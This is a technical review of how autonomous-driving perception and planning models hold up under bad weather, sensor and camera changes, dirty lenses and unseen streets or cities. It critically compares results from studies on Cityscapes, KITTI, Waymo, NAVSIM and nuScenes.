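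In *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024) trained PSPNet, a segmentation network, on Cityscapes images with 24 kinds of simple alteration, including colour shifts, rotation, blur and noise. During training, they repeatedly measured which strengths of each alteration affected the model most, and used those strengths to alter the next images. They then tested the same model on clean images, images with ImageNet-C filters, and real bad-weather images from ACDC.

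Compared with a baseline without this training, mIoU rose from 24.9 to 32.6 on the filters and from 14.6 to 26.3 on ACDC. (The paper's tables disagree about which ACDC column is mIoU and which is average class accuracy. Since mIoU also penalises false alarms, it can't be the higher of the two, so the figures here are the lower ones.)

After the training, scores rose even more in real weather than on the filters. Much of that gain may come from a general improvement in the model, because its clean score also doubled, from 35.7 to 71.8. The baseline labelled more pixels correctly on corrupted images (66.4%) than on clean ones (63.8%), which suggests a problem with its training or scoring.

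A fairer comparison is with the best ready-made training recipe Zheng and colleagues found for the same network. Their method beat it by 2.0 points on clean images, 1.1 on the filters and 0.5 on ACDC. All three scores rose, and the clean score rose most, as one would expect from a slightly better model with no special robustness to weather.

They also trained reduced versions of their method, which test more directly whether the filter score is a good guide during development.

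| Training | Filters (mIoU) | ACDC (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| Changes to colour, blur and noise only | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Geometric changes only | 31.4 | 27.2 |
| All changes, strengths not tuned to the model | 31.4 | 27.1 |
| Full method | 32.6 | 26.3 |

The version with only colour, blur and noise changes scored 1.5 points below the baseline on the filters but almost 10 points above it in real weather. A developer who relied on the filter score would have rejected that training as harmful. They would also have chosen the full method over two versions that did slightly better on ACDC, although differences of less than a point may be chance. The baseline's odd clean score means the comparison with it deserves some caution, but the result still suggests that a higher filter score does not reliably predict better performance in real conditions.

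### Darkness is a separate problem

The same training can work very differently in fog and at night, which an average over all of ACDC hides. Zheng and colleagues reported results by condition for six ways of altering the training images, and the methods that did best in fog tended to do worst at night. Their own method had the highest mIoU in fog, 48.6, but scored only 9.2 at night. AutoAugment, which uses alterations chosen in advance by a separate search, scored 35.3 in fog and 15.5 at night, the best night result of the six.

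Zheng and colleagues suggest that their method included too few dark images in training, because it limited each type of alteration, including darkening, to one in 25 training examples. Giving darkening more weight might help. But even AutoAugment's night score was less than half its fog score, so choosing the best of these methods would leave most of the problem with night driving unsolved.

Mahin and colleagues found a similar gap for detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes. Compared with clear daytime, average precision fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain and 16% to 24% in snow, but by no more than 3% in fog. The smallest detector, YOLOv8n, found about half of the buses in clear daytime images but only 5 of the 57 in night images.

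The detector's confidence scores would not have revealed the problem. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a detector is and how often it is right. For YOLOv8n this was 0.014 at night, slightly better than the 0.016 in clear daytime. The measure covers only the objects a detector reports, so the 52 missed buses did not affect it. A planner that slows down when confidence is low would get no warning about a bus the detector missed.

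These figures measure the effect of weather less precisely than they appear to. Some of the counts are tiny, with 22 trucks in the night images and 23 buses in the fog images. All five detectors also scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather. Fog does not make buses easier to see, so either those 23 buses were unusually easy to detect or the two datasets differ in ways other than weather. They almost certainly do, since BDD100K and ACDC come from different continents.

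Agnihotri and colleagues largely avoided that difficulty by pairing ACDC with Cityscapes, which covers similar places. Their correlation of 0.759 therefore applies to changes in weather and light, and is not evidence of how the same models would rank in Singapore in any weather.

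## What happens when the sensors change?

Sensor shift covers three cases that affect the data differently:

- A degraded sensor, such as a lens covered in mud or water, a camera dazzled by low sun, or a unit that has failed. The viewpoint stays the same but some of the information is lost.
- A different sensor of the same kind, such as a lidar with fewer beams, a camera with a wider lens, or another image processor, which turns a camera's raw readings into a picture. The same car then covers a different number of laser points or pixels.
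- The same sensor mounted elsewhere, for example higher up on a van. Every object appears from a new angle.

### German detectors and American cars

Much of the evidence on changed lidars comes from training a detector on one public dataset and testing it on another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, using the lidar-based detector PointRCNN and five datasets. One of these, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, and another, Waymo's, in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. On nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 11.9 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for one trained on Waymo.

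The detector had found many of the cars it was scored as missing. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by more than 70%, measured as the volume they shared divided by the total volume they covered together. A perfectly centred box that is 12% too small in length, width and height overlaps by only 0.88³, or 68%, and counts as a failure. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 40% in tests on KITTI, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as those trained on KITTI. KITTI has the smallest labelled cars of the five datasets and Waymo the largest, and each detector tended to predict boxes of the size it had trained on.

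Their correction, statistical normalization, has three steps:

1. Subtract the average height, width and length of cars in the original dataset from the averages in the new one.
2. Add the differences to every labelled car in the original data, and stretch or shrink the laser points inside each box to fit.
3. Train the detector further on these altered scenes.

| Treatment of the KITTI-trained detector | Average precision on Waymo |
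|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Size difference added to its finished boxes | 16.2 |
| Further training on resized German cars | 53.3 |
| Further training on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| True size given to every detected car | 77.1 |
| For comparison: detector trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

Resizing the cars in the training data recovered 56% of the loss. Adding the same size difference to the detector's predicted boxes did little. The detector had already enlarged its boxes somewhat in response to the larger cars, so the full correction made them too large.

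Giving each car its true size recovered 65 of the 73 points lost, although this is a diagnostic and not a usable fix. Wang and colleagues conclude that regional differences in car size are the main obstacle. The best-selling car in Germany was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf, and in the United States it was a five-metre Ford pickup.

Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that regional car preferences are not the whole explanation. The KITTI-trained detector scored 51.8 on a dataset that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto, but only 11.9 on Waymo. Palo Alto is next to Mountain View, and people there presumably drive similar cars. Giving the detector the true box sizes raised both scores to about the same level (74.8 and 77.1), so most of the gap between them came from the labelled sizes. Waymo sorts objects into four types and Lyft into nine, so Waymo's labels may group larger vehicles with cars.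 Wang and colleagues checked that most boxes fit tightly around the laser points, but this check cannot show whether larger vehicles were labelled as cars.

The average sizes in these experiments also came from the new dataset's own labels. An operator entering a new country would not have those labels, although Wang and colleagues suggest using vehicle registrations or sales figures instead.

### Sensors, labels or place?

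Moving from KITTI to Waymo changes the country, the lidar and the labelling rules at once. Lidars alone differ a great deal between datasets. KITTI's has 64 beams spanning 28 degrees vertically, while the one in nuScenes has 32 beams spanning 27 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, about six of KITTI's would hit a car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away, compared with about three of those in nuScenes.

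Beam count doesn't fully describe a lidar setup. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) notes that the lidar setups used for KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo also differ in rotation speed, vertical beam pattern and the number of units working together.

Changing the lidar can even raise a detector's score. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes and scored its detections from a bird's-eye view, ignoring height. It scored 73.4 on nuScenes, 78.8 on Waymo and 89.0 on Lyft. They suggest that lidar quality matters more in testing than in training.

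Researchers disagree about which difference does the most harm. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that a detector trained on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, did poorly on nuScenes, and attributes this to differences between the lidars. But the locations and labelling rules also differed, so the result can't show that the lidars were responsible.

*UniFlow* (2025) suggests a different explanation, that detection transfers less well than scene flow because datasets define their object classes inconsistently. Scene flow is the task of estimating how each laser point moves, which does not require anyone to decide what counts as a car. Training scene flow models on several datasets improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar ones, and the density of the laser points made little difference.

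Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, removed much of this confusion by using two vehicles in the same region of Japan and one set of labelling rules. Their robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and smaller units around it. Their bus has lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a single roof unit would leave large blind spots along its sides.

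| Training data | Average precision on the bus |
|---|---|
| Robotaxi only | 53.1 |
| Bus only | 62.0 |
| Robotaxi, then 10% of the labelled bus data | 61.8 |
| Both vehicles together | 64.5 |
| Robotaxi, then machine-labelled bus data | 52.0 |

With the unfamiliar lidar layout, the detector scored 8.9 points lower than when it was trained on data from the bus, and a small amount of labelled data almost closed the gap. The drop from KITTI to Waymo was far larger, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Tanaka and colleagues matched detections by the distance between box centres, so a box of the wrong size could still count as a match.

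Even the 8.9 points probably overstate the effect of the lidars. Most of the gap came from buses, on which the robotaxi-trained detector scored 36.4, compared with 86.6 after training on both vehicles. Averaged over the other four classes, the two detectors were less than 2 points apart. The robotaxi-trained detector was also weak on buses in the robotaxi data (49.7), and adding the bus vehicle's recordings raised that score to 66.4. Those recordings may simply contain more useful examples of buses.

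Training on data from both vehicles together improved the scores on each. *UniFlow* notes that combining public datasets for detection has often failed to bring such gains. The contrast fits its suggestion about inconsistent labels, although the public datasets also come from different places.

### Camera height and focal length

A single camera does not measure distance directly, so a detector has to infer it. One cue is how far below the horizon an object meets the road. For a level camera on a flat road:

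pixels below the horizon = f × h / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, h is the camera's height and d is the distance to the object.

Suppose a developer trains a detector with cameras 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, then installs it on a vehicle with cameras at 1.8 metres. The point where a car 30 metres away meets the road shifts from 50 to 60 pixels below the horizon. In the training data, 60 pixels corresponded to a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 60, or 25 metres, so a detector relying on this cue places the car 5 metres too close. A detector trained with the higher cameras and moved to the lower ones would instead place the car at 36 metres, which is more dangerous because the vehicle might brake too late.

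A wider lens also changes the detector's estimate of how far away the car is. If the camera stays at 1.5 metres but its focal length falls to 640 pixels, the car meets the road only 32 pixels below the horizon in the image, and the detector places it 47 metres away.

Many detectors receive each camera's position and focal length as input, which should prevent these errors but does so only partly. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took two published detectors trained on nuScenes and ran them on real vehicles whose cameras sat 0.2 to 0.3 metres higher. On a vehicle with one camera, even after correction for the lens, the detectors underestimated the distance to vehicles within 10 metres by about 6% and 8%. The formula predicts errors of 11% to 16% for detectors that rely on this cue alone, so these two presumably also used others, such as the apparent size of a car.

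Zhu and colleagues corrected one of the detectors in stages on a vehicle with five cameras, without changing the detector's trained parameters or using any labels from the new vehicle.

| Corrections, added in turn | Average precision for vehicles |
|---|---|
| Correct camera measurements only | 4.1 |
| Images redrawn to match the original lenses | 20.0 |
| Camera height | 20.7 |
| Timing of the detector's memory | 42.0 |

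The new vehicle's frame rate causes a timing problem regardless of where the cameras are. One detector combines each frame with a memory of earlier ones and had learned to update that memory every half second, but the new vehicle records a frame every tenth of a second. The other detector had a similar problem and gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second.

These gains must come from the sensors rather than the place, because the corrections used only the camera measurements and frame rates. It is harder to say how much of the total loss the corrections repaired, because Zhu and colleagues did not train a detector on the new vehicle for comparison, and their reference labels came from an automatic lidar system whose output an AI model had reviewed.

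In a comparison of public datasets, a camera-based detector trained on nuScenes scored 4.0 on Waymo, while one trained on Waymo scored 55.2. CoIn3D, a method that retrains the detector with artificial views from other camera arrangements, raised the first score to 38.1, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The rest could reflect differences in location or labeling, or an imperfect correction for the cameras.

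Better detection sometimes helped the planner. In 16-second closed-loop simulations, correcting the first detector reduced a rule-based planner's collision rate from 25.8% to 15.2% of events. When the planner was given the true position of every object, the rate was 6.9%. Correcting a third detector roughly doubled its average precision, from 20.4 to 40.5, but a learned planner using it succeeded slightly less often (58.9% against 59.4%). Better detection can therefore fail to improve driving, even on the same vehicle and the same streets.

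A simulator can change the cameras while keeping everything else the same. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) replayed identical scenes in the CARLA driving simulator with 14 camera arrangements, or rigs, on vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine. Three of the four detectors they tested almost completely failed when the field of view changed. One change, from 65 to 90 degrees, cuts the focal length from about 1,005 pixels to 640 at their image size, nearly the same change as in the lens example above.

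Training the detector on a mixture of six sensor rigs helped on average, but on three unseen rigs it still scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than detectors trained on those rigs.

Bader and colleagues also developed a measure of how different two camera rigs are, based only on their cameras' position, direction and field of view. For three of the detectors, it predicted fairly well which moves would reduce performance most, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 on rigs they had not used to tune it. For the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10. An operator could use such a measure to decide which new vehicles to test first, but it could not replace testing.

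One study concludes that camera position matters most because it received the largest weight in the study's formula. That reasoning is weak, since the weights apply to quantities in different units. In the same study, removing each term in turn showed that field of view mattered most for two detectors and camera position for a third.

These results also come from weak detectors. The best one averaged only 16.3 out of 100 on the rig it was trained on, so the percentage losses are measured against low scores. The simulator leaves out lens distortion and differences between image processors, so the study can't show what effect changing them would have.

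### Mud on the lens

Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, tested how dirt affects the path an end-to-end model plans. They blended transparent overlays of dirt and frost, captured from a real camera, into recorded images from NAVSIM's second version, including the front view. They compared a standard planner with the same planner plus a memory of Google Street View images, stored every 5 metres along the intended route, and scored both with the benchmark's extended version of PDMS.

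| Overlay | Standard planner | With street imagery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 (−10.9%) | 45.1 (−7.2%) |
| Frost | 34.6 (−22.9%) | 38.1 (−21.6%) |
| Mild mud | 42.3 (−5.8%) | 47.9 (−1.4%) |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 (−53.2%) | 32.8 (−32.5%) |

The stored street images helped in heavy mud, where the planner that used them lost 15.8 points and the one without them lost 23.9. In frost they gave no extra protection, and both planners lost just over 10 points. The percentage loss in frost is smaller with the images only because that planner started from a higher score.

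Stored images can also be wrong or out of date, which matters in a region where the operator has little recent imagery. When Yeon and colleagues replaced them with images from a location 500 metres away, the score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, slightly above the standard planner's 44.9. They ran this test with clean cameras, so it doesn't show what would happen with both a muddy lens and wrong stored images.

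Because the scenes are identical with and without mud, the experiment establishes that hiding those parts of the image harms the plans. The dirt also has realistic shapes rather than random ones. But pasting it onto a finished image leaves out what happens on a real lens. A dark patch of mud can make the camera brighten the rest of the frame, water bends light, and dirt builds up or washes off as the vehicle moves. A planner's 53.2% loss under this overlay is therefore not an estimate of its loss with real mud on the lens.

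It has not been established whether synthetic sensor faults predict real ones. PriorEye, DRIVE-C and the lidar filters of Kong and colleagues all add the damage after recording, so they can't be used to test this. The correlations between filters and real weather can't be used either, because the cameras in those comparisons were not faulty.

A developer could run a suitable test fairly simply by mounting two identical cameras side by side, putting mud on one lens, and driving. The developer could then compare the planner's loss on the muddy recording with its loss on the clean recording after adding a digital overlay of the same mud.

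## How much do driving models lose in places they have not seen?

Most benchmark scores come from streets that also appear in the model's training data. The cars that collect driving data pass the same places many times. If one recording of a junction goes into the training set and another into the test set, the model is tested on new traffic at a junction from its training data. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

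Researchers had already found the problem in online mapping, the task of drawing lanes and kerbs from live sensor data. As Poh and colleagues recount, *StreamMapNet* (Yuan et al., 2024) showed that the standard training and test splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 overlap geographically by about 85% and 54%, respectively. On splits without the overlap, mapping models lost about half their accuracy. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2024) then analysed the overlap in detail.

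A mapping model can redraw a street it has memorised. It was less clear whether memorising streets would help a planner, because driving benchmarks score only the planned path.

### Testing on new streets

Poh and colleagues split NAVSIM geographically to test driving models in places they had not seen, assigning whole districts to training, validation or testing. The share of test scenes within 4 metres of a training scene fell from 89.6% to 0.2%, and the remaining few are on district borders. All four cities still appear in every set, as do rarer settings such as roundabouts and drop-off zones.

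Four planners were trained on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. The baseline, Ego-MLP, receives only data on the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place.

Testing each model on its own split's test set hides most of the loss. Measured this way, LTF's PDMS (NAVSIM's driving score) falls by only 0.3 points, and Ego-MLP's rises by 2.3. Ego-MLP can't have become better at unfamiliar places, so its gain must come from the different mix of scenes. For example, scenes from Las Vegas make up 56% of the geographic test set but 34% of the original one.

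Poh and colleagues therefore also compared each pair of models on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither model had trained on. The model from the original split had usually trained on another recording of the same street, while the model from the geographic split had not.

| Model | Original split | Geographic split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
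| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP's 1.5-point loss is a rough estimate of the effect of changing the training data, apart from any memory of places. Subtracting it leaves losses of 1.9 to 4.6 points for the models with sensors, though these may respond differently to the same change. DiffusionDrive and LTF each had three training runs per split, and the loss appeared in every pairing of runs. The other two models had one run per split.

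Most of DiffusionDrive's loss comes from scenes that score zero. Their share rises from 5.4% to 10.6%, while the average of the remaining scenes falls only from 92.5 to 91.1:

- Original split: 0.946 × 92.5 = 87.5
- Geographic split: 0.894 × 91.1 = 81.4
- Only the share of zeros changed: 0.894 × 92.5 = 82.7

On new streets, DiffusionDrive's typical plan is almost as good as on familiar ones, but its plans fail completely about twice as often. The extra zero scores from these failures account for 4.8 of the 6.1 points lost.

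Those failures vary in severity. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive and LTF planned paths a few decimetres too far left after training on the geographic split. Both paths left the road surface and scored 0, while the versions trained on data from that street scored 98. About half of DrivoR's loss comes from similar exits of less than half a metre. DiffusionDrive's failures are more serious, with exits of at least half a metre accounting for 2.7 points of its loss and collisions on the road for another 1.4.

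### What the models remember

If memory causes the loss, it should appear only where the original training set included a drive past the same spot. Poh and colleagues tested this by comparing the 6,769 scenes that had a training drive within 5 metres, heading the same way, with the 1,172 that did not. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at the visited places and 0.7 at the others. DrivoR lost 4.0 and 0.3 points, and Ego-MLP lost 1.6 and 0.8.

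At visited places, LTF scored 5.0 points lower when trained on the geographic split than when trained on the original split. Elsewhere it scored 2.8 points higher, but that gain comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore and disappears without them. Training on the original split therefore improved each model's driving only on streets it had seen in training.

Training on other scenes from the same place helped DiffusionDrive about as much as training on the exact scene. The original-split model led by about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, and by almost the same margin on new scenes from places in its training data.

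DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of the car's surroundings, which gives more direct evidence. The cameras cannot see about 65% of the mapped area, which is either outside the images or behind something. The table shows how much the predicted road overlaps the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and training | Visible road | Hidden road |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original split | 0.66 | 0.65 |
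| DiffusionDrive, geographic split | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LTF, original split | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LTF, geographic split | 0.54 | 0.40 |

After training on the original split, DiffusionDrive draws hidden road almost as accurately as visible road. Neither model keeps information from earlier frames, so an earlier view of the road can't explain this. In one scene, the benchmark's map leaves out an area that looks drivable. Models trained on that street also left it out, while models that hadn't trained there included it.

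Training models to draw maps does not cause the memorisation. When Poh and colleagues removed the map task from training, DiffusionDrive's drop in unseen places stayed at about 5.5 points, and LTF's rose from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a map task, also loses points.

SparseDrive, an end-to-end model with separate detection and mapping parts, performed worse when nuScenes was split by geography. Its map accuracy fell from 55.1 to 22.3 out of 100, a drop of about 60%. Its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, or about seven more colliding paths per thousand. The paper does not describe a common set of test scenes for this comparison, so some of the change may come from a harder test.

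Testing models on streets they have memorised also distorts comparisons between them. On the 7,941 scenes, DrivoR led DiffusionDrive by 5.7 points after training on the original split and by 8.3 after training on the geographic one. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 points to 4.2. The four models kept the same order, but many published methods are only about a point apart on NAVSIM, and a difference that small could easily disappear on new streets.

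### The dispute over Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) reached a different conclusion about memorisation in *Driving on Memory*. They first showed how useful knowledge of a place can be by replacing DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives near the same spot. The planner also received the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command. Although it could not detect surrounding traffic, it scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features.

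Using stored features instead of cameras worked much less well in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator with longer routes and more demanding traffic. The planner with stored features had a driving score of 34.7, compared with 61.0 for the one with cameras.

In that experiment the researchers supplied the memories during the test. To find out whether ordinary DrivoR stores places in its own parameters, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh recordings from its training data and tested it there on NAVSIM's second version. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Removing two simulated towns from Bench2Drive's training data left the driving score in those towns almost unchanged (61.0 and 61.2). The researchers concluded that memorised locations are unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

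Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other models and found a large loss. They tested on recorded scenes from the original benchmark.

| Model | Trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without it | Loss in Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 85.8 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| LTF | 79.4 | 68.8 | 10.6 |
| Ego-MLP | 55.4 | 52.1 | 3.3 |

The three models lost less than a point in the other cities. On the recorded scenes of NAVSIM's second version, DiffusionDrive (19.4 points) and LTF (15.9 points) lost even more in Pittsburgh.

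The two experiments differ in their test scenes and in their models. Of the two, only Löwens and colleagues included the second version's artificial views, which lie off the recorded path, so a memorised route may be less useful there. But the combined score also includes the recorded scenes. If DrivoR had lost 15 points or more on those, it would have needed a large improvement on the artificial views to score higher overall.

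DrivoR probably does memorise, at least to some extent. In the comparison on 7,941 scenes, it lost 9.1 points, more than LTF did, at the Pittsburgh locations that training drives had passed.

The two studies may also have removed different amounts of data. Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of the training set after removing Pittsburgh, while Poh and colleagues kept 91%. There is also no obvious reason why never having seen a city would make a model drive 3.7 points better there, so a change of that size may be partly chance.

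No one has yet trained DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh and reported its scores on the recorded scenes and the artificial views separately. The loss on recorded scenes is well supported for DiffusionDrive and LTF, but the effect on artificial views will remain unknown until someone runs that experiment.

### From a new street to a new city

The geographic split's training data still includes Boston's road markings, traffic lights and double-parked cars, so testing on new Boston streets doesn't show how a model performs in a new region. Leaving Pittsburgh out of training is closer to what an operator faces when expanding, although the training data still includes Boston and Las Vegas, which share many American road conventions with Pittsburgh.

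It is unclear whether excluding a whole city from training hurts performance more than excluding individual streets. Across all Pittsburgh scenes in the 7,941-scene comparison, the geographic split lowered LTF's average score by about 6.6 points and DiffusionDrive's by about 14.3. Excluding Pittsburgh entirely lowered their scores by 10.6 and 10.8 points, a larger loss for LTF but a smaller one for DiffusionDrive. The two tests also use different Pittsburgh scenes.

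Planners perform much worse when trained on a single city. Naeinian and colleagues trained planners on one NAVSIM city at a time and tested them in all four without further training, so the results in the other three cities measure zero-shot transfer. The table shows PDMS for LTF with its usual backbone, a network pretrained on labelled photographs.

| Training data | Hours | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
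|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 100.3 | 87.0 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 67.2 |
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 87.2 | 63.6 | 50.9 | 41.9 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.2 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 44.3 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 59.3 | 43.9 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Some cities are harder than others, so comparing models within a column, where the test city is the same, is more informative than comparing one model's scores across a row. The model trained only in Pittsburgh scored higher in Las Vegas (68.2) than in Pittsburgh (51.7), but in Las Vegas it was still 19 points behind the model trained there.

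In Pittsburgh, the models trained only on Boston or only on Las Vegas scored 23 to 24 points below the one trained on all four cities. Poh and colleagues' LTF lost only 10.6 points when trained on the three other cities. It scored 68.8, compared with 51.7 for the model trained on Pittsburgh alone. The comparison is approximate because the two groups' training runs differ (with all four cities, LTF scored 79.4 in Poh and colleagues' run and 74.4 in the other). Even so, training on three other cities seems to have prepared LTF for Pittsburgh better than training on a small amount of Pittsburgh data did.

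The variety of training data may matter more than the volume. LTF scored 50.9 in Pittsburgh when trained on 73 hours from Las Vegas alone, and 68.8 when training also included about 18 hours from the other two cities. An operator planning to expand could learn more from a few hours in each of several cities than from another month in the first one, although two training runs from different groups are weak evidence for that.

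### Boston to Singapore

The largest losses in this literature come from nuScenes, a dataset with only two cities. Naeinian and colleagues trained LAW, an end-to-end planner, on one city and tested it in the other. With its standard backbone, a Swin Transformer trained on labelled photographs, moving from Boston to Singapore multiplied the average path error by 9.77 and the collision rate by 19.34. The reverse move multiplied them by only 1.28 and 1.07.

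The next table gives the errors behind these ratios, along with three other backbones that learned from unlabelled images.

| Backbone | Planner trained in | Path error in Boston | Path error in Singapore | Collision rate in Boston | Collision rate in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled photographs | Boston | 0.60 m | 5.86 m | 0.32% | 6.19% |
| Swin, labelled photographs | Singapore | 1.11 m | 0.87 m | 0.62% | 0.58% |
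| I-JEPA (large), photographs | Boston | 0.59 m | 3.61 m | 0.29% | 5.00% |
| I-JEPA (large), photographs | Singapore | 5.60 m | 0.73 m | 3.49% | 0.37% |
| I-JEPA (small), driving images | Boston | 0.79 m | 0.95 m | 0.65% | 0.49% |
| I-JEPA (small), driving images | Singapore | 3.50 m | 2.50 m | 6.53% | 3.74% |
| DINOv2 (small), photographs | Boston | 2.38 m | 3.50 m | 2.01% | 3.48% |
| DINOv2 (small), photographs | Singapore | 3.80 m | 3.69 m | 6.80% | 3.90% |

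The tenfold increase is one model's result and does not measure how different the two cities are. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive's path error roughly doubled from Boston to Singapore. After training on Boston alone, the model had an error of 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore.

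SparseDrive's collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51%, or 10 to 51 times as high. In Singapore, its rate was still far below the Swin model's 6.19%. Its relative increase was larger than the Swin model's in two of the three districts, but that ratio is so large only because SparseDrive had almost no collisions in Boston.

In a rough comparison, SparseDrive's path error was 0.76 metres on new streets in cities it had trained on and at least 1.06 metres in a new city. For this model, changing the city seems to matter more than changing the streets. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, because Boston makes up only 56% of the nuScenes training set.

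Singapore's streets are probably not inherently much harder to plan for. After *RoCA* (2026) trained a small version of SparseDrive further on labelled Singapore data, the model's path error there was 0.55 metres.

All these losses depend on the baseline score. On nuScenes, the home test probably includes many streets the model saw in training, because the standard training and test sets overlap heavily, and this makes the loss in another city look larger. *CityGen* (2026) proposes training on all Singapore scenes and testing on all Boston scenes. It scores detection, segmentation and planning separately, which could help locate the loss. But its reference model is trained on all of nuScenes. If that includes the Boston test scenes, some of the measured gap will come from scenes the reference model has memorised.

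### Is left-hand traffic to blame?

Naeinian and colleagues suggest Singapore's left-hand traffic as a reason for the poor results there, and it is certainly one cause. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a simulated street in Singapore where two vehicles controlled by a Boston-trained planner approach each other. Each drifts to its right, as it would in Boston, and they collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. The paper also shows Boston-trained planners failing in narrow lanes and among dense stationary obstacles, where the side of the road isn't the obvious problem.

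Several other results are hard to explain by driving side alone:

- On NAVSIM, the Boston-trained LTF scored 24 points below the model trained on all four cities in Pittsburgh, which drives on the right, and 23 points below it in Singapore. PDMS ignores driving direction, though, so it probably understates the effect in Singapore.
- SparseDrive's collision rate was 0.51% in Holland Village but 0.10% in Queenstown, two districts of Singapore that both drive on the left.
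- The Swin model's path error in Singapore was already 3.55 metres after one second, about the width of a lane. A car can hardly cross a whole lane in that time, so the planner was probably getting the speed wrong as well.

The harder direction also differs between models. The Swin model did worse going from Boston to Singapore, but the large I-JEPA model did worse going from Singapore to Boston (7.67 times its home error, compared with 6.12 times in the other direction). If the side of the road were the main cause, we would expect most models to have some trouble in both directions, yet the Swin model lost little going from Singapore to Boston.

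Naeinian and colleagues have become more cautious. In their March 2026 abstract, they singled out moves from right-hand to left-hand traffic as especially harmful. In their June abstract, they mention traffic conventions only as one item in a list with road layout and visual surroundings. Testing a Singapore-trained model in another city that drives on the left would be a simple way to see how much of the loss remains when the driving side stays the same, but neither nuScenes nor NAVSIM includes such a city.

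### Pretraining on driving images

The best result for the move to Singapore came from self-supervised pretraining, in which the backbone learns from unlabelled images before planner training begins. One such method, I-JEPA, hides part of an image and trains the network to predict its own internal description of the missing part. With a small I-JEPA backbone pretrained on nuScenes driving images, Naeinian and colleagues cut the path-error ratio from 9.77 to 1.20 and the collision ratio from 19.34 to 0.75.

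The absolute errors support this result. An error of 0.95 metres and a collision rate of 0.49% in Singapore are much lower than the Swin model's 5.86 metres and 6.19%.

Other ratios near 1 are misleading. DINOv2, another self-supervised method, has a path-error ratio of 1.03 from Singapore to Boston. Its error barely rose, from 3.69 metres to 3.80, because it was already high in Singapore.

The successful I-JEPA backbone also fails in the other direction. Its planner, when trained on Singapore, had a path error of 2.50 metres there and 3.50 in Boston, far worse than the Swin model in both cities. An operator who chose this backbone for its ratio of 1.20 could get much worse results after training it in a different city.

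Pretraining on driving images was not enough by itself to keep path errors low in a new city. The study tested 12 variants pretrained this way, using three self-supervised methods, and ten of them had path errors between 3.5 and 4.1 metres in Singapore after training on Boston data. The two that did well both used I-JEPA with wide images that keep the cameras' original proportions, but the study doesn't establish why that combination worked.

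The figures also need checking. Each comes from a single training run. For the best model, the main results give a Boston error of 0.79 metres and a collision rate of 0.65%, but the supplement gives 1.38 metres and 1.31%. Several other home-city results in the supplement are identical to results from the other city, which looks like a copying error. The Singapore error is 0.95 metres in both the main results and the supplement, so the model's good performance there is less doubtful than the ratio of that error to the Boston error. The June abstract drops the ratios and attributes the improvement only to "some domain-specific self-supervised methods".

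On NAVSIM, the benefit of pretraining depended on the sensors. For the camera-only LTF, the better variants of pretraining on nuScenes with MAE, a method that reconstructs hidden parts of an image, raised the average score in unseen cities by about 3 to 6 points.

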